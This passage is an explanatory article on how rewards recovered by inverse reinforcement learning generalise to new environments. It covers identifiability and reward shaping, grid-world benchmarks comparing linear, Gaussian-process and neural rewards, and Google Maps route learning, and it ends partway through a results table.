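# How rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning generalise to new environments

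## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and what it means for a reward to transfer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it is given. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates it to the older study of revealed preferences in psychology and economics.

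Many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to capture in a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, then discover by trial and error that the reward must also account for the gap to the car in front, the gap to the car behind, and so on. A good driver can demonstrate the merge without listing these factors. In the best-known early application of inverse reinforcement learning, engineers learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recordings and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

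Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive partly because it saves the designer time. Another attraction, though much harder to achieve, is that a reward learned from an expert in one environment might produce the right behaviour in another where nobody has demonstrated anything.

### A commuter and her reward

Suppose a woman drives to work every morning. The standard model of her situation is a Markov decision process. The *state* is the junction where she is now, and her *actions* are the roads she can take from it. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after an action. A road usually leads where the map shows, but occasionally a raised bridge sends her back. The *reward* is a number for each step, say minus one for every minute on the road and minus five for a toll. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t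 steps from now by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

An observer has the map and a log of the commuter's trips but does not know her reward. The IRL problem is to find a reward that best explains the trips. The commuter is the *expert*, the agent whose behaviour the observer assumes to be good under some hidden true reward.

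A reward can depend on the state alone, written r(s); on the state and the action, r(s, a); or on the state, the action and the next state, r(s, a, s′). The choice of form determines whether some learned rewards transfer to a new environment.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the field its first algorithms and its central promise, that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The commuter's policy, for example, is a list of turns that is useless in another town, but her dislike of delays and tolls still applies there. Arora and Doshi argue that even a little more noise in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same.

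All of this is true of the commuter's *actual* reward. IRL instead produces a reward that fits her behaviour, and the argument for transfer does not automatically apply to that reward.

### Fitting a reward to behaviour

The first algorithms assumed that the expert always acts optimally. Real people do not, and a single odd turn would rule out every sensible reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one. When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the probability of a whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions from start to finish) is

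p(trajectory) = exp(total discounted reward of the trajectory) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one. Higher-reward trips are exponentially more likely, and no possible trip has probability zero. If the commuter has two routes to work, with totals of −20 and −21, she takes the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other, or on 73 per cent of mornings.

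The observer fits a reward by searching for the one that makes the recorded trips most probable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the procedure for a reward that is a weighted sum of features such as minutes and tolls. Starting from arbitrary weights, the observer computes how a driver with those weights would behave under the model and compares her average feature counts with the real commuter's. If the modelled driver pays more tolls, the observer increases the penalty on tolls; if she spends more minutes in traffic, the observer increases the penalty on minutes. The observer repeats this until the averages match. A neural network reward has no fixed features to count, but the update is still the difference between two averages, one over the expert's trips and one over the model's.

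If the commuter's true reward is a weighted sum of those same features, then a policy that matches her feature counts earns as much true reward as she does, even when the learned weights are wrong. But this guarantee covers only the policy, and only in the town where she drives. If every toll in this town is on a bridge and every bridge has a toll, the two counts are always equal. Only the sum of their weights then affects the predictions, and how to divide that sum between tolls and bridges cannot be determined from the data. A driver who hates heights and a driver who hates paying can therefore behave identically in this town but choose different routes in a town with free bridges.

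The simple formula also needs deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer give an example with a safe path of two steps to a state worth 1, and a shortcut that reaches the same state half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The safe path is clearly better. But if the formula is extended by multiplying in the transition probabilities, the agent in the resulting model can, in effect, secure the lucky outcome by giving up log 2 (about 0.69) of reward, so with enough discounting the shortcut looks attractive. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL fixes this by modelling each choice as depending only on what the agent can know when it chooses. Under deterministic dynamics the two versions agree.

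### The set of rewards on offer

An observer always limits her search to a *reward class*, a set of reward functions that she picks. The class might contain all weighted sums of three road features, all ways of assigning one number to each road, or every function that a certain neural network can represent.

A class of rewards can be too limited to explain the expert's behaviour, a problem called *underfitting*. If the class contains only multiples of road length and the commuter goes out of her way to avoid tolls, no reward in the class explains her trips well, and observing more trips will not help. Arora and Doshi count the dependence on well-chosen features among the main difficulties of IRL, because the features have to capture every aspect of the expert's preferences and also distinguish those aspects from one another.

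A rich class has the opposite problem, *overfitting*, in which the reward explains the demonstrations through details that do not hold outside them. With one free number per road, the observer can closely reproduce the commuter's habits, including the month she avoided the high street because of roadworks. The fitted reward then gives the high street a low number, as though she disliked it. Checking predictions on withheld trips will catch much of the overfitting but not all of it, because those trips come from the same town in the same month.

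A small class of reward functions forces the observer to generalise, possibly wrongly. With a large class, she can fit any behaviour but has little guidance about roads the commuter never drove.

### Why a good fit leaves the reward open

Suppose the class is right, the data are unlimited and the expert behaves just as the model assumes. The reward is still open.

Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, and the condition is short enough to write down. Let the reward depend on the state only and list its values in a vector R. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for the action the expert takes, relabelled so that it has the same name everywhere, and let P be the matrix for any other action. Then the expert's policy is optimal exactly when

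(P₁ − P)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every alternative action. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy, so the inequality just requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as the alternatives do. R = 0 satisfies it. So does any R with the same number in every state, because then all states are equally valuable and every policy is optimal. If two rewards satisfy it, so does their sum. And the transition matrices appear on the left-hand side, which means that the training environment itself helps to determine which rewards count as explanations. Change the dynamics and the set changes with them.

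Ng and Russell dealt with this degeneracy by adding their own preferences. They mainly preferred rewards under which the expert's policy does clearly better than the alternatives, but they also favoured small rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. These tie-breakers are reasonable, but nothing in the commuter's behaviour supports them.

The maximum-entropy model does get rid of the constant reward in most cases. A constant reward predicts that the commuter chooses among routes of equal length at random, and if she plainly does not, its likelihood is poor. (Where trips can end early, a constant is no longer innocent. Gleave and Toyer mention a result on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls: a fixed payment for every step until then is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping.) What the model cannot remove is *potential shaping*. Choose any function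 Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the discounted sum of the extra terms along a trajectory, the +γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. If Φ is zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the trajectories' order unchanged. Their probabilities under the maximum-entropy formula don't change either, because the shift cancels against Z, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish r from r′.

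### Two actions change places

A very small environment shows the problems this ambiguity can cause. From the starting state s₀, action a leads to state G and action b leads to state N. The episode ends after one step in G or N. The true reward is 1 in G and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. Taking a is therefore worth 0.9, because the reward arrives one step later, and taking b is worth 0.

We can now shape this reward with Φ(G) = 1 and Φ = 0 elsewhere. The reward for taking a in s₀ becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the reward for being in G becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The reward now comes from the action that leads to G instead of from being in G. The new reward explains the expert's behaviour exactly as well as the old one, because under the maximum-entropy model the expert takes a about 71 per cent of the time with either reward.

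Then someone swaps the actions, so that a leads to N and b leads to G. The learned reward is a table with one entry for each state and action, and the entry for a in s₀ is still 0.9.

| Reward | Before: take a, reach G | Before: take b, reach N | After: take a, reach N | After: take b, reach G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaped, stored per state and action | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

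An agent that plans with the true reward switches to b, but one that plans with the shaped reward keeps taking a, ends up in N and earns a true reward of 0 when 0.9 was available.

The failure here arises when the learner stores a reward of 0.9 for action a without recording that the bonus was for arriving in G. Shaping alone does not cause it. Gleave and Toyer prove that potential shaping preserves the best policy under *all* dynamics, provided that the reward may also depend on the next state. In the formula above, any action that leads to G earns the bonus, so an agent that re-evaluates the formula after the swap assigns 0.9 to b and chooses correctly. This is the argument for rewards that depend only on the state, since they cannot store a separate value for each action.

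Letting the reward depend on the next state does not solve the problem by itself, though. Before the swap, b is never seen to lead from s₀ to G, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward a learner assigns to that transition. When the dynamics are random, even the transitions that do occur are constrained only on average. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid on which an attempt to move right ends, with equal probability, one cell to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. The other three directions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward outcomes, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the mirror-image leftward outcomes the same values with the signs reversed. On the slippery grid the two rewards are interchangeable, since an attempt to go right is worth 1 on average under either.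 If the floor is dry, so that every move goes where the agent intends, an agent maximising the first reward goes right and one maximising the second goes left.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, with no limit on the reward class, keeping the new dynamics close to the old ones gives no protection in the worst case. If the environment stays the same, the ambiguity is harmless under the maximum-causal-entropy model, provided the expert behaves as the model assumes. Any two rewards that explain the expert's behaviour equally well then also rank all policies identically in that environment.

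### What "a new environment" can mean

Papers on IRL use "new environment" for different kinds of change, and a reward that transfers under one kind may fail under another. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorts research on policy generalisation by which part of the decision process varies, and the same approach works for rewards.

The mildest change is a new *starting point*. Suppose the commuter stays the night with a friend and drives to work from there. The map and destination stay the same, and the learned reward only has to be right about some roads she seldom used. A new *goal* is harder to handle because the destination is part of what she wants. The fitted reward helps with a trip to the airport only if the observer can change the destination and leave the rest of the reward, her distaste for tolls and traffic lights, unchanged.

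*Unseen states* are roads or whole towns that appear in no recorded trip. Arora and Doshi are fairly hopeful that the reward probably just needs extending to the new states, whereas a policy might have to be discarded. The reward class determines whether and how the reward extends. Weights on road features give a reward for any road. A neural network does too, but its output for an unseen road may be meaningless. A table with one entry per road gives no reward for a road that isn't in it.

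With *new dynamics*, the states stay the same but actions have different consequences, as in the swapped actions and the dried floor. A change in the discount factor is a similar case, because shaping cancels only if the agent discounts at the γ used in the shaping. Suppose an agent can go from s₀ to a final state s₂ directly or through s₁, and the reward is shaped with γ = 0.9, Φ(s₁) = 100 and Φ = 0 at the other states. If the agent also discounts at 0.9, shaping adds 90 for entering s₁ and subtracts 0.9 × 100 = 90 for leaving it, so the two cancel. If the agent discounts at 0.8, shaping subtracts only 80 for leaving, so the detour gains 10 from shaping alone. A larger Φ(s₁) would increase this gain without limit.

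Last, the reward may go to an agent with a *new body*, as when the commuter's preferences are used to plan routes for a delivery lorry or a bicycle. Formally, this changes the dynamics and often the set of actions, so a reward defined on particular actions may be meaningless for the new agent. No algorithm can tell from car journeys whether she would want the same things on a bicycle, since hills take no effort in a car.

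### Regret, and what exactly moves

Comparing such cases requires a measure of failure. Distance between reward functions is a poor measure, because a shaped reward can differ greatly from the true one and still produce identical behaviour, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can differ in the one state that matters. Counting the states where the resulting policies disagree has a similar flaw, since a single wrong action in a crucial state may cause the whole task to fail.

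The usual measure is *regret*. Write J(π) for the expected total of discounted *true* reward that a policy π earns in the new environment. Let π* be the best policy there for the true reward, and π̂ the best policy there for the learned one. Then

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the learned reward leads to a policy as good as the optimal one, even if the two policies differ. Both policies are scored under the true reward. In the example with the swapped actions, the regret is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, because the learned policy gains none of the available reward. Arora and Doshi describe a similar measure, inverse learning error, which compares the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. They point out that it can only be computed if the true reward is known. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true reward because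 they wrote it. Nobody knows the true reward of a real commuter, so researchers use substitutes such as how well the learned reward predicts trips held out from training.

Regret as defined here applies to transferring a *reward*. The observer keeps the learned reward unchanged, and a planner or learning algorithm finds a new policy for it under the new dynamics. Transferring the *policy* means using the expert's policy unchanged in the new environment. Transferring the reward takes more work, since it requires either a model of the new environment or practice in it, and is worthwhile only if the reward contains information that the policy does not.

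A reward that explains the expert's behaviour may not transfer to a new environment. For any expert policy that gives every action some probability, we can define a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action in each state. Under the maximum-entropy model, this reward explains the expert perfectly, and Gleave and Toyer show that the basic form of adversarial IRL, a popular IRL method, recovers exactly this reward when training succeeds. But the reward only restates the policy. In the two-action world, it is about −0.34 for a and −1.24 for b, a difference of 0.9, and zero afterwards. An agent trained on it after the swap will prefer a, as the expert did before the swap, and will have the same regret as if it had copied the old policy.

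## Simulated grid worlds: linear, Gaussian-process and neural rewards compared

In a simulated world, researchers can compute regret exactly and compare reward classes on the same demonstrations. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) did this in a small world called Objectworld, which researchers still used as a benchmark in 2026.

### Objectworld

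Objectworld is a square grid, 32 cells by 32 in the main experiments, with coloured objects in random cells. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in any of four directions or stay where it is, and 30 per cent of the time it slips in some other direction. The reward is positive in cells within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors that do not affect the reward.

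The learner receives the dynamics but not this rule. For every cell, it also receives the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. With two colours there are four distances, and the rule uses only two of them. In another version of the test, 32 yes-or-no features (closer than one cell, closer than two cells and so on) replace each distance, for 128 in all.

Levine and colleagues gave each method between 4 and 128 example paths of eight steps, all from one random world. A simulated expert produced the paths by following the maximum-entropy model, so it made mistakes. Sixteen paths cover at most 128 of the world's 1,024 cells. The researchers measured the regret of each learned reward, which they call the expected value difference, in the training world and in four new worlds with the objects in other places. They repeated each test eight times. Their poster for the same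 work gives ten new worlds instead of four.

A reward can transfer to the new worlds only if it is a function of the features. A table with one reward value per cell would be useless there, because the same cells lie beside different objects.

### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

The simplest such function is a linear reward, w₁a + w₂b + c, where a is 1 if a cell is near colour 1 and 0 otherwise, b is the same for colour 2, and c is a constant. Being near colour 2 therefore adds w₂ to the reward, whether or not the cell is also near colour 1. Under the true rule (taking the rewards to be 1, −1 and 0), being near colour 2 adds 2 if the cell is also near colour 1 and nothing if it isn't, so no single value of w₂ fits both cases.

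The weights w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2, for example, are right about three of the four kinds of cell:

| The cell is near | True reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither colour | 0 | 0 |
| Colour 1 only | −1 | −1 |
| Both colours | 1 | 1 |
| Colour 2 only | 0 | 2 |

An agent that plans with this reward seeks a colour 2 object with no colour 1 nearby and stays there, where the true reward is zero. Other weights would lead to other mistakes. Using all 128 yes-or-no features doesn't solve the problem either, because their weighted sum is still a sum of separate functions, one for each distance. This is underfitting, which more demonstrations cannot fix. In the experiments, linear maximum-entropy IRL improved with more paths, and improved further with a prior that favoured zero weights, but it always performed worse than the non-linear method. It did even worse with the raw distances, since a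 linear reward can only rise or fall with distance at a constant rate.

A linear reward could match the true reward exactly if the designer added one more feature, the product ab, which is 1 only when both colours are near. The true reward is then −a + 2ab, which counts as linear because linearity depends on the features someone has chosen.

### A prior over rewards

Levine and colleagues' alternative was a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Instead of fixing a formula for the reward, it specifies how closely the rewards of any two states should agree. The function that does this is the *kernel*, which in its basic form is

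k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)²).

Here x and y are the feature lists of two states, β sets the overall spread of the rewards, and λₖ is the weight on feature k. A weight of zero removes the feature. Two states with identical features get the same reward. With β = 1 and a single feature of weight 1, the rewards of two states that differ by 1 in that feature have a correlation of 0.61. If the states differ by 3, the correlation drops to 0.01, and one state's reward is almost no guide to the other's.

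The learner stores rewards u at a limited number of reference points, mostly the feature lists of states on the expert's paths. The reward of any other state x, in the old world or a new one, is then

r(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹u,

where kₓ lists the kernel values between x and the reference points, and K holds the values among the reference points themselves. A state thus takes its reward mainly from the reference points it resembles. If it resembles none of them, its reward is close to zero.

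The learner fits the model by choosing u, β and the weights λₖ together to maximise the sum of two terms. One is the log-probability of the expert's actions under the maximum-entropy model. The other is the log-probability of u and the kernel settings under the prior, which penalises complicated rewards and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. The learner can still choose a reward that changes abruptly, but only if it makes the expert's actions probable enough to outweigh the penalty.

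With 16 or more paths, the Gaussian process consistently produced rewards that performed as well as the true one. With 32 paths, it still did so with as many as 12 colours, when only two of the 24 distances mattered. For the raw distances, it used a modified kernel that lets the reward change sharply around one distance and stay flat elsewhere. This probably helped, because it suits a rule made of thresholds.

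An earlier method by the same three researchers fails in the opposite way to the linear method. It combines the given features into new ones, so it can represent non-linear rewards, but it assumes that the expert makes no mistakes. On Objectworld it produced an overly complex reward under which the expert's mistakes were optimal.

Testing on new worlds matters because a bad reward can still score well in training. Levine and colleagues also simulated a three-lane motorway, where the driver should go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Speed and police interact much as the two colours do in Objectworld. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than the older methods on the motorway that supplied the demonstrations, but far better on new motorways. The older methods found rewards that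 were good enough for one stretch of road but relied on the wrong features. The Gaussian process also did better when the demonstrations came from people driving the simulated car.

### Neural networks and Binaryworld

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a neural network with two hidden layers to compute a cell's reward from its features. Training compares how often the expert and the model visit each cell, then uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights based on the differences. Without the hidden layers, the procedure reduces to the linear method.

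The network's only explicit prior is a mild penalty on large weights. On Objectworld, the Gaussian process did well with only a few demonstrations. The network needed more, but it caught up as the number grew, both in the training world and in new ones. It also overfitted very slightly more when the researchers added distracting colours. However, the time needed to evaluate the network doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it was trained on, whereas a Gaussian process becomes slower as it needs more reference points.

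Wulfmeier and colleagues then built Binaryworld, where the reward is harder to capture because it depends little on any single feature. Every cell is randomly blue or red, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

The kernel is badly suited to this world. Turning one red cell blue in a block with four blue cells changes a single feature, but it changes the reward from positive to negative. Two blocks with four blue cells each, none in the same positions, differ in eight features but have the same reward. With β and all the weights equal to 1, the kernel gives the first pair a correlation of 0.61 and the second pair 0.02, although the second pair should have the higher correlation. Learning the weights doesn't help much, because all nine features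 are equally relevant. Large weights would stop similar patterns from influencing each other, but then the learner would have to see each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns separately.

A linear reward has no chance here, since with equal weights it can only go steadily up or down with the number of blue cells. A network can count them and then bend the result. If n is the number of blue cells, the function

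max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

equals 1 at n = 4, −1 at n = 5 and 0 at every other whole number from 0 to 9. Each max(0, ·) is what one hidden unit of this type of network computes, so four units are enough to represent the rule. Training still has to find them, of course.

With 128 demonstrations, the neural network reconstructed the reward map with high accuracy. The Gaussian process was accurate on some of the patterns that appeared in the demonstrations but inaccurate on those that didn't, and its reward was too smooth overall. The network also had clearly lower regret. More demonstrations would help the Gaussian process, though largely by covering more of the 512 patterns.

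### Learning what counts as similar

Gaussian processes have trouble in Binaryworld when they measure similarity on the raw features, but they can avoid this by learning a different measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) stacks two Gaussian processes. The first maps a state's features to new coordinates, and the second applies a kernel to those coordinates to get the reward. Two blocks, each with four blue cells, can then be close together in the new coordinates however their colours are arranged. When Jin and colleagues plotted the new coordinates for Binaryworld, states with the same reward formed clear clusters, whereas states with different rewards were mixed together in the original features.

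The ordinary and deep Gaussian processes both had satisfactory regret in the Binaryworld that supplied the demonstrations, but the deep one did significantly better in a new world with no demonstrations. It also did better on Objectworld, in both training and transfer. Jin and colleagues did not include a neural network, so they did not test whether the deep Gaussian process needs fewer demonstrations than one.

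### Bias, variance and ready-made features

Statisticians have a standard way to describe these differences. Suppose we could repeat the experiment with many sets of demonstrations, all of the same size, and fit a reward r̂ to each. (We would first have to settle which of the equivalent rewards to compare, for instance by fixing the constant.) For a state x with true reward r(x), the average squared error is

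E[(r̂(x) − r(x))²] = (E[r̂(x)] − r(x))² + Var(r̂(x)).

The first term is the squared *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over all the sets of demonstrations. The second is the *variance*, or how much the fitted reward depends on the set the learner received. A linear reward on Objectworld has a large bias that no amount of data removes. A flexible class can have almost no bias, but its variance is high until the learner has many demonstrations or a prior that constrains it. The prior has to suit the world. The kernel assumes that similar features mean similar rewards, which is usually true in Objectworld, so it reduces variance there while adding little bias. In Binaryworld, the same assumption introduces bias.

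Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, tested the trade-off by changing the features. They ran a linear and a Gaussian-process version of the same algorithm on a simulated robot arm and on a point moving across a plane. In both tasks the reward had a peak in the centre with four pits around it, plus a penalty for large actions. One set of features was 25 smooth bumps on an even grid, and a weighted sum of these can reproduce the peak and the pits. With the bumps, both versions learned to navigate the plane correctly from 32 new starting points, and the linear one needed fewer examples. When the researchers replaced the bumps on the robot-arm task with just the position of the arm's tip, only the Gaussian-process version could learn the reward.

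So a designer who already knows the right features gains nothing from a more flexible class of rewards and needs more demonstrations to learn one. Levine and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that they had chosen benchmark tasks that would be hard for linear rewards, and that they expected linear methods to do about as well as flexible ones wherever good features were available.

The number of parameters poorly predicts which class of reward will do best. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) gives each state the reward −½d², where d is the distance from its feature list to a single learned point. In flat space this is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, so it fails on Objectworld for the same reason as the weighted sum. In hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which volume grows exponentially with radius, the features interact. On a 32-by-32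 Objectworld with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards had lower regret than the linear, flat-distance and neural ones, including in four new worlds. A smooth reward with one peak cannot reproduce Objectworld's sharp thresholds, but it evidently comes close enough to produce a good policy. Rusu and colleagues did not test a Gaussian process. In a separate experiment, a hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the paths of museum visitors better than a neural network with 1,601.

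### What stayed the same in the new worlds

In Objectworld, a new world has its objects in different cells but keeps the same grid, actions and chance of slipping, so the transition matrices are identical. Only the features of each cell change, and the same random process generates them, so many cells in the new world resemble cells in the old one. These grid tests therefore measure how well a learner has worked out the relation between features and reward, and hardly test changed dynamics. Every reward class in the comparison also assigns rewards to states alone, so none could include a bonus for a particular action, as the shaped reward did in the example with the swapped actions.

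The designers also made the task easier by computing the true reward from the same features they gave the learner. Wulfmeier and colleagues removed some of this help by giving a deeper network only the raw map of objects or colours, so that it had to learn the spatial relations itself. The network needed more demonstrations, but with enough of them it approached the results obtained with the ready-made features, which it could not have beaten because those features were already ideal. Nobody can supply ideal features for real drivers, whose journeys were later used in a much larger comparison of reward classes on Google Maps. The grid-world experiments also left the dynamics unchanged, while other experiments changed them by using a shifted maze and a disabled robot.

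## Google Maps: four reward classes on real journeys

The designers of Objectworld knew which features determined the reward, but a map company can use only what its map records. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned rewards for roads from trips people made with the app's navigation switched on. They first released the work in 2023 and described it as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

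The road graph has about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn into the next one. The map gives the predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type, and whether the street name changes. The trips span two weeks, and the researchers removed those with loops, poor GPS or unusual length. They split the rest by date into a training set and an evaluation set. Training used 110 million routes and validation used 10 million. The average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 road segments.

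### One reward for every destination

In this model, each trip ends in a state that the driver cannot leave and that gives zero reward. Every earlier step has a zero or negative reward. Trips to the airport and the station therefore take place in slightly different environments, with the same roads but different final states. The same reward applies to both, because a U-turn or a muddy lane is equally bad for the driver wherever she is going. This is the new-goal kind of transfer, and it is easy here because we know each destination from where the recorded trip ends.

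Storing policies would take far more space than storing rewards. With 200 million states and, say, three turns from each, a table of rewards has 600 million entries, while a table of policies needs that many for every possible destination, or about 10¹⁷ in all. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the highest-reward route.

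Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained separate parameters for each, so drivers in different regions have different rewards, though each reward applies to all destinations.

### Four classes of reward

The *linear* class is a weighted sum of the features, with 3,900 weights worldwide. The *neural network* has two hidden layers of 18 units, and its regional copies have 144,000 parameters in total. The *per-edge* class has a separate parameter for every edge of the road graph, 360 million in all. An ℓ1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the parameters' absolute values, keeps each parameter at exactly zero unless changing it improves the fit to the trips enough to outweigh the penalty. The fourth class adds the network's output to the per-edge parameters.

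Training for all four classes started from a hand-tuned reward that combined predicted travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives results for driving in nine cities, with the four learned classes trained using the researchers' own algorithm.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact-route accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | .4034 | – |
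| Hand-tuned | – | .4274 | – |
| Linear | 3.9 thousand | .4552 | 3.930 |
| Neural network | 144 thousand | .4626 | 3.590 |
| Per-edge | 360 million | .4926 | 26.748 |
| Network plus per-edge | 360 million | .5030 | 2.881 |

Exact-route accuracy is the share of evaluation trips on which the highest-reward route matches the driver's route on every segment. For driving worldwide, the combined class raised accuracy from the hand-tuned reward's .4283 to .4958, an improvement of about 16 per cent. The four classes ranked in the same order for scooters and mopeds.

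The per-edge parameters gained 3.7 percentage points over the linear reward, while the network gained only 0.7. In the simulated grid worlds, the linear reward failed because it could not combine the features correctly. On real roads, the larger problem seems to be missing or incorrect map data, which no combination of the map's features can supply. The network was small, though, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

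An accuracy of .5030 is also better than it looks. If 60 of every 100 drivers take one route between two places and 40 take another, a planner that always proposes the same route can match at most 60 of them. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, note that drivers choose different routes even in identical traffic, so they estimate road costs for each traveller and trip. Their method reproduces observed routes better than standard route-choice models do.

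### Why the two scores disagree

The model also assigns a probability to the driver's whole route, which is the product of the probabilities of its turns. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over trips, so lower is better. A score of 2.881 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.6 per cent, and the linear reward's 3.930 to about 2 per cent. The per-edge reward's 26.748 corresponds to about two in a trillion, even though it finds the exact route more often than the linear reward does.

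Both results are possible because accuracy depends only on which route has the highest total reward, whereas likelihood also depends on the size of the gaps between routes. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers take route A and 10 take route B. A reward that puts A ahead by 2.2 predicts this split almost exactly, and the average negative log-likelihood is 0.33. If we multiply the reward by 100, A is ahead by 220. The model then gives B almost no probability, so the ten drivers who took it raise the average to 22. The planner proposes A in both cases, so its accuracy stays at .90. Rewards that are too small also hurt the likelihood, because the model chooses almost at random at every junction and the errors add up over a long trip.

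Barnes and colleagues don't explain the 26.748, but the scale of the reward is a likely cause, judging from their training details. In the linear and neural classes, changing a few weights rescales the whole reward. The per-edge parameters are corrections to the hand-tuned reward and all start at zero, so rescaling that reward would mean changing millions of them, with a penalty for each change. The score was also almost the same, between 26.7 and 26.9, under all three probabilistic training algorithms, which suggests that the reward class is responsible. When the researchers added the network, which can set the scale, to these parameters, the score fell below that of the network alone.

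Kim and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, since many sets of road costs produce the same shortest path. They added a term to the training objective that ties the costs to average travel times.

The scale of the reward doesn't affect regret for a planner that always takes the best route, but it matters for forecasting how traffic will divide between two detours when a bridge closes. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of IRL and related methods for travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) recommend measuring probabilities as well as routes, since a model can predict a plausible best route even when its distribution over routes is badly estimated.

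### The gate in Nottingham

In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private property because it has a large gate, although the gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly use the road. The hand-tuned reward penalised the road heavily, so Google Maps sent people along a longer, narrower detour. The per-edge model learned a large positive correction for the gated segment, and the planner began to suggest the road that drivers preferred.

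A linear or neural reward cannot make this correction for one road alone, because it gives the same value to any two roads in a region with the same features, and on the map this road looks like one that really is private. The per-edge parameter works because it doesn't depend on the features.

Corrections can also be negative. In Spokane, flexible posts blocked a segment that the map showed as drivable, and the model learned to avoid it. A third case, in Syracuse, resembles the one in Nottingham except that the road is occasionally closed, and on those days a fixed positive correction is wrong.

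### Memorising places

The Nottingham correction compensates for an error in the map rather than reflecting any special liking drivers have for that stretch of road. Other per-edge parameters can just as easily fit the effects of a burst water main or a street festival. This is a form of overfitting in which the learner memorises a reward for each place instead of learning what people like about places.

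The per-edge reward can mislead a planner when conditions change. Suppose the roadworks on the commuter's high street add five minutes, and a parallel street has the same features. A linear reward must give the two streets the same value, but the per-edge reward can give the high street an extra −5. When the roadworks end, the −5 remains, and a planner that uses it will take a detour of up to five minutes to avoid a clear road.

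The per-edge parameter does not help on roads that are new to the learner. Training changes a road's parameter only if drivers use the road or the model predicts that they will. Otherwise the parameter stays at zero, and the planner relies on the rest of the reward, which is the hand-tuned part in the per-edge class and the network in the combined class. The planner can therefore still score a new road, but only from its features.

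### Rewards moved to another region

Barnes and colleagues also tested whether a reward learned in one region works in another. The table gives the change in accuracy, in per cent, compared with a reward learned in the test region.

| Learned in | Tested in Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
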